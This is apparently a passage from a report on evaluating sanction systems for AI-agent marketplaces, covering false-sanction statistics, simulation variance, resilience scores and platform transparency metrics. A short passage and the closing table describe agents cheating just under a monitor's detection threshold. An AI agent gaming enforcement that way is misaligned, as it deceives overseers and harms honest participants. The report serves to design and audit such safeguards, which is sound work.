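The last test is a drill in which the host sanctions one of its test agents, lets the verdict spread and then reverses it. The host should check whether the agent's score, stake and permissions have been restored and whether every marketplace that received the verdict has corrected it, and record how long each correction takes. If scores depend on other agents' ratings, it should check again after the next recalculation, which may lower the score again. The host can't read the private notes of other operators' agents, but it can have the test agent offer them a trade and see whether they still refuse.

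### How many cases are enough

If the true rate of false sanctions were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent innocent cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none in 300 cases therefore supports a rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, seeing none in n cases supports a rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level. One false sanction in 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

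A false sanction rate below 1% can mean a lot of false sanctions. If a host makes 100,000 decisions a day about innocent agents, a rate of 0.1% produces 100 false sanctions daily. A test of 300 cases with no false sanctions can't rule out a rate that would produce 900 a day. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no false sanctions, and supporting less than one false sanction a day takes about 300,000. Testing before launch is therefore not enough for a host of this size, which will also need to reverse false sanctions quickly.

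The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real ones and that errors are independent. If all 300 cases come from one model, they show little about an agent whose model phrases things differently. The host should test 300 cases for each common model.

### Why one run is not enough

Simulated groups vary much more than separate test cases, because one agent's act can change what all the others do next. The table shows the number of crimes in ten runs by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, five with witnesses and five with a signed record. The rules were identical within each column.

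| Pair of runs | Proof by witnesses | Proof by signed record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 123 |
| 2 | 68 | 89 |
| 3 | 46 | 13 |
| 4 | 67 | 33 |
| 5 | 65 | 2 |
| Total | 267 | 260 |

Someone who had run only the first pair would have concluded that a signed record makes crime six times as common, and someone who had run only the last pair would have thought that it almost eliminates crime. If results vary as much as they do in the right-hand column, a host would need about 60 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that one of them halves crime.

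Ng and Shen ran each version of their attack only once, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The most harmful version reduced honest agents' utility by 13.3%, but the first version raised it by 14.0%. Ng and Shen suggest that the first attackers accidentally helped the market by trading more. With only one run per version, either change could be partly due to chance.

### Recovery from a wave of false sanctions

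A faulty update to a monitor could falsely flag hundreds of agents in one day. A host can judge how well the group recovers by measuring its *cooperative resilience*. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in the face of events that threaten its joint welfare. Ng and Shen summarise the measurement in four stages: baseline, disruption, adaptation and recovery.

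The method compares the disrupted group with the same group left undisturbed. Let F be its performance as a share of the baseline from the disruption to the worst point, and G the share from the worst point to the end of the recovery period. If these phases last a and b weeks, and the clock starts at the disruption, the score is

(aF + bG)/(a + b).

Suppose a marketplace normally completes 1,000 orders a week. After a wave of false suspensions, it completes 800 in the first week and 600 in the second, its worst week. Over the next eight weeks it completes 7,000. F is then 0.7, G is 0.875 and the score is 0.84. The published formula counts the time before the disruption as perfect performance. Including ten normal weeks beforehand would raise the score to 0.92, so a host should leave those weeks out.

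Total orders can recover even if the falsely suspended agents never do, because competitors take over their customers. The host should therefore calculate a separate score for those agents' income. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues combine such scores with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values. If the score is 0.95 for orders and 0.30 for the suspended agents' income, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the harmonic mean is 0.46.

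Their method for repeated disruptions is less suitable. It averages two successive scores and then raises the result if the second score is higher, so a group that scores 0.5 and then 0.9 gets 0.98, while one that scores 0.9 both times gets 0.90. A host should report the score for each disruption separately.

Comparing two schemes also requires a common baseline. A market that falls from 500 orders to 450 keeps 90% of its trade, and one that falls from 1,000 to 800 keeps 80%, but the second still serves far more buyers. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) used a shared baseline to compare people with GPT-4 agents in an apple-harvesting game. People scored higher, and the agents did better when they could talk to each other. GPT-4 is far behind current models, and the disruptions were disappearing apples and a greedy bot,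 so we still don't know how well agents recover from false sanctions.

### What platforms publish about their accuracy

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made this more specific. For each type of moderation system, platforms must report three figures and explain how they calculated them:

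- **Accuracy**, the share of all decisions that are correct
- **Precision**, the share of flagged items that really break the rules
- **Recall**, the share of violations that the system catches, which is the detection rate

The largest platforms must also break these figures down by language. All online platforms must report how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and how long they typically took to decide on a complaint. The false positive rate is given only as an example, and reporting it is optional.

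Accuracy is the least informative of the three. The marketplace's monitor is 94.9% accurate, but a monitor that never flagged anyone would reach 98%, because only 2% of agents break the rule. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) makes this objection and adds that the Act does not specify what counts as the correct answer. Precision is better, but it also depends on how common violations are. In the earlier example, it fell from 27% to 8% even though the monitor flagged innocent agents at the same rate.

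TikTok's reports show how hard it is to compare such figures. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals in the EU and an accuracy rate of 99.2%. For the second half, it reported about 112 million removals. According to Social Media Today, automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and 97.6% of their decisions were correct. In the second report, TikTok counted comments for the first time and described the 97.6% as precision, so the change in the figures does not mean that moderation got worse.

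If the 97.6% applies to all automated removals, TikTok's systems wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day. Other figures suggest errors could be more common. Worldwide, TikTok removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million (4.8%) after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. However, the 4.8% covers different content and includes human decisions.

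The measured precision of a scheme depends heavily on who decides which penalties were correct. Suppose the marketplace counted every penalty as correct unless it was reversed on appeal. If all violators but only 10% of innocent agents appealed, about 6 of the 67 penalties would be reversed. The host could then report a precision of 91%, when the true figure is 27%.

The new format has not yet made the reports reliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first standardised reports of eight platforms against 630 million individual records the platforms had submitted. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Zornetta (2026) argues that such reports are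 useful only if outsiders can verify them, and considers the Act's independent audits one of its main improvements.

A marketplace for AI agents could, with little effort, report how many known innocent cases it tested, how many of them it sanctioned, and how severely, with separate figures for each widely used model. An outside auditor should choose the cases so that the marketplace can't pick easy ones.

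### Warning signs after launch

Once the scheme is running, the host should keep running the tests and watch for changes in the figures. The cause of a change is rarely clear from a single figure. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* discusses a sharp rise in Meta's enforcement, which could have meant more violations or more mistakes, and recommends looking at both the number of appeals and their success rate. Because many innocent agents never appeal, the host should also review a random sample of penalties.

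Some warning signs follow from the rules. The regulator in Ng and Shen's market acted if an agent cheated in more than 40% of its trades over five rounds. An agent that made one trade per round could therefore cheat in two of every five rounds without triggering this rule. If many agents cheat in exactly 40% of their trades, they have probably found the threshold.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Correction |
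|---|---|---|
| One model's agents receive far more sanctions than their share of activity would suggest | The monitor reacts to the model's phrasing, or the agents share a bug | Pause the penalties, and test reworded inputs with a different kind of monitor |
| Few operators appeal | Notices go unread, the deposit is too high, or operators expect to lose | Contact a sample of operators, lower the deposit and review severe penalties automatically |
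| Agents with clean records or reversed sanctions leave | False penalties cost them more than they gain by staying | Require more evidence, reduce penalties and compensate agents for mistakes |
| Restored agents get no work | Old copies of the verdict remain, or a low score keeps buyers away | Repeat the reversal drill, recompute scores and offer small jobs |
| Violations cluster just below a threshold | Agents or their operators have learned how much they can get away with | Make each violation unprofitable, and weight it by the harm it does |
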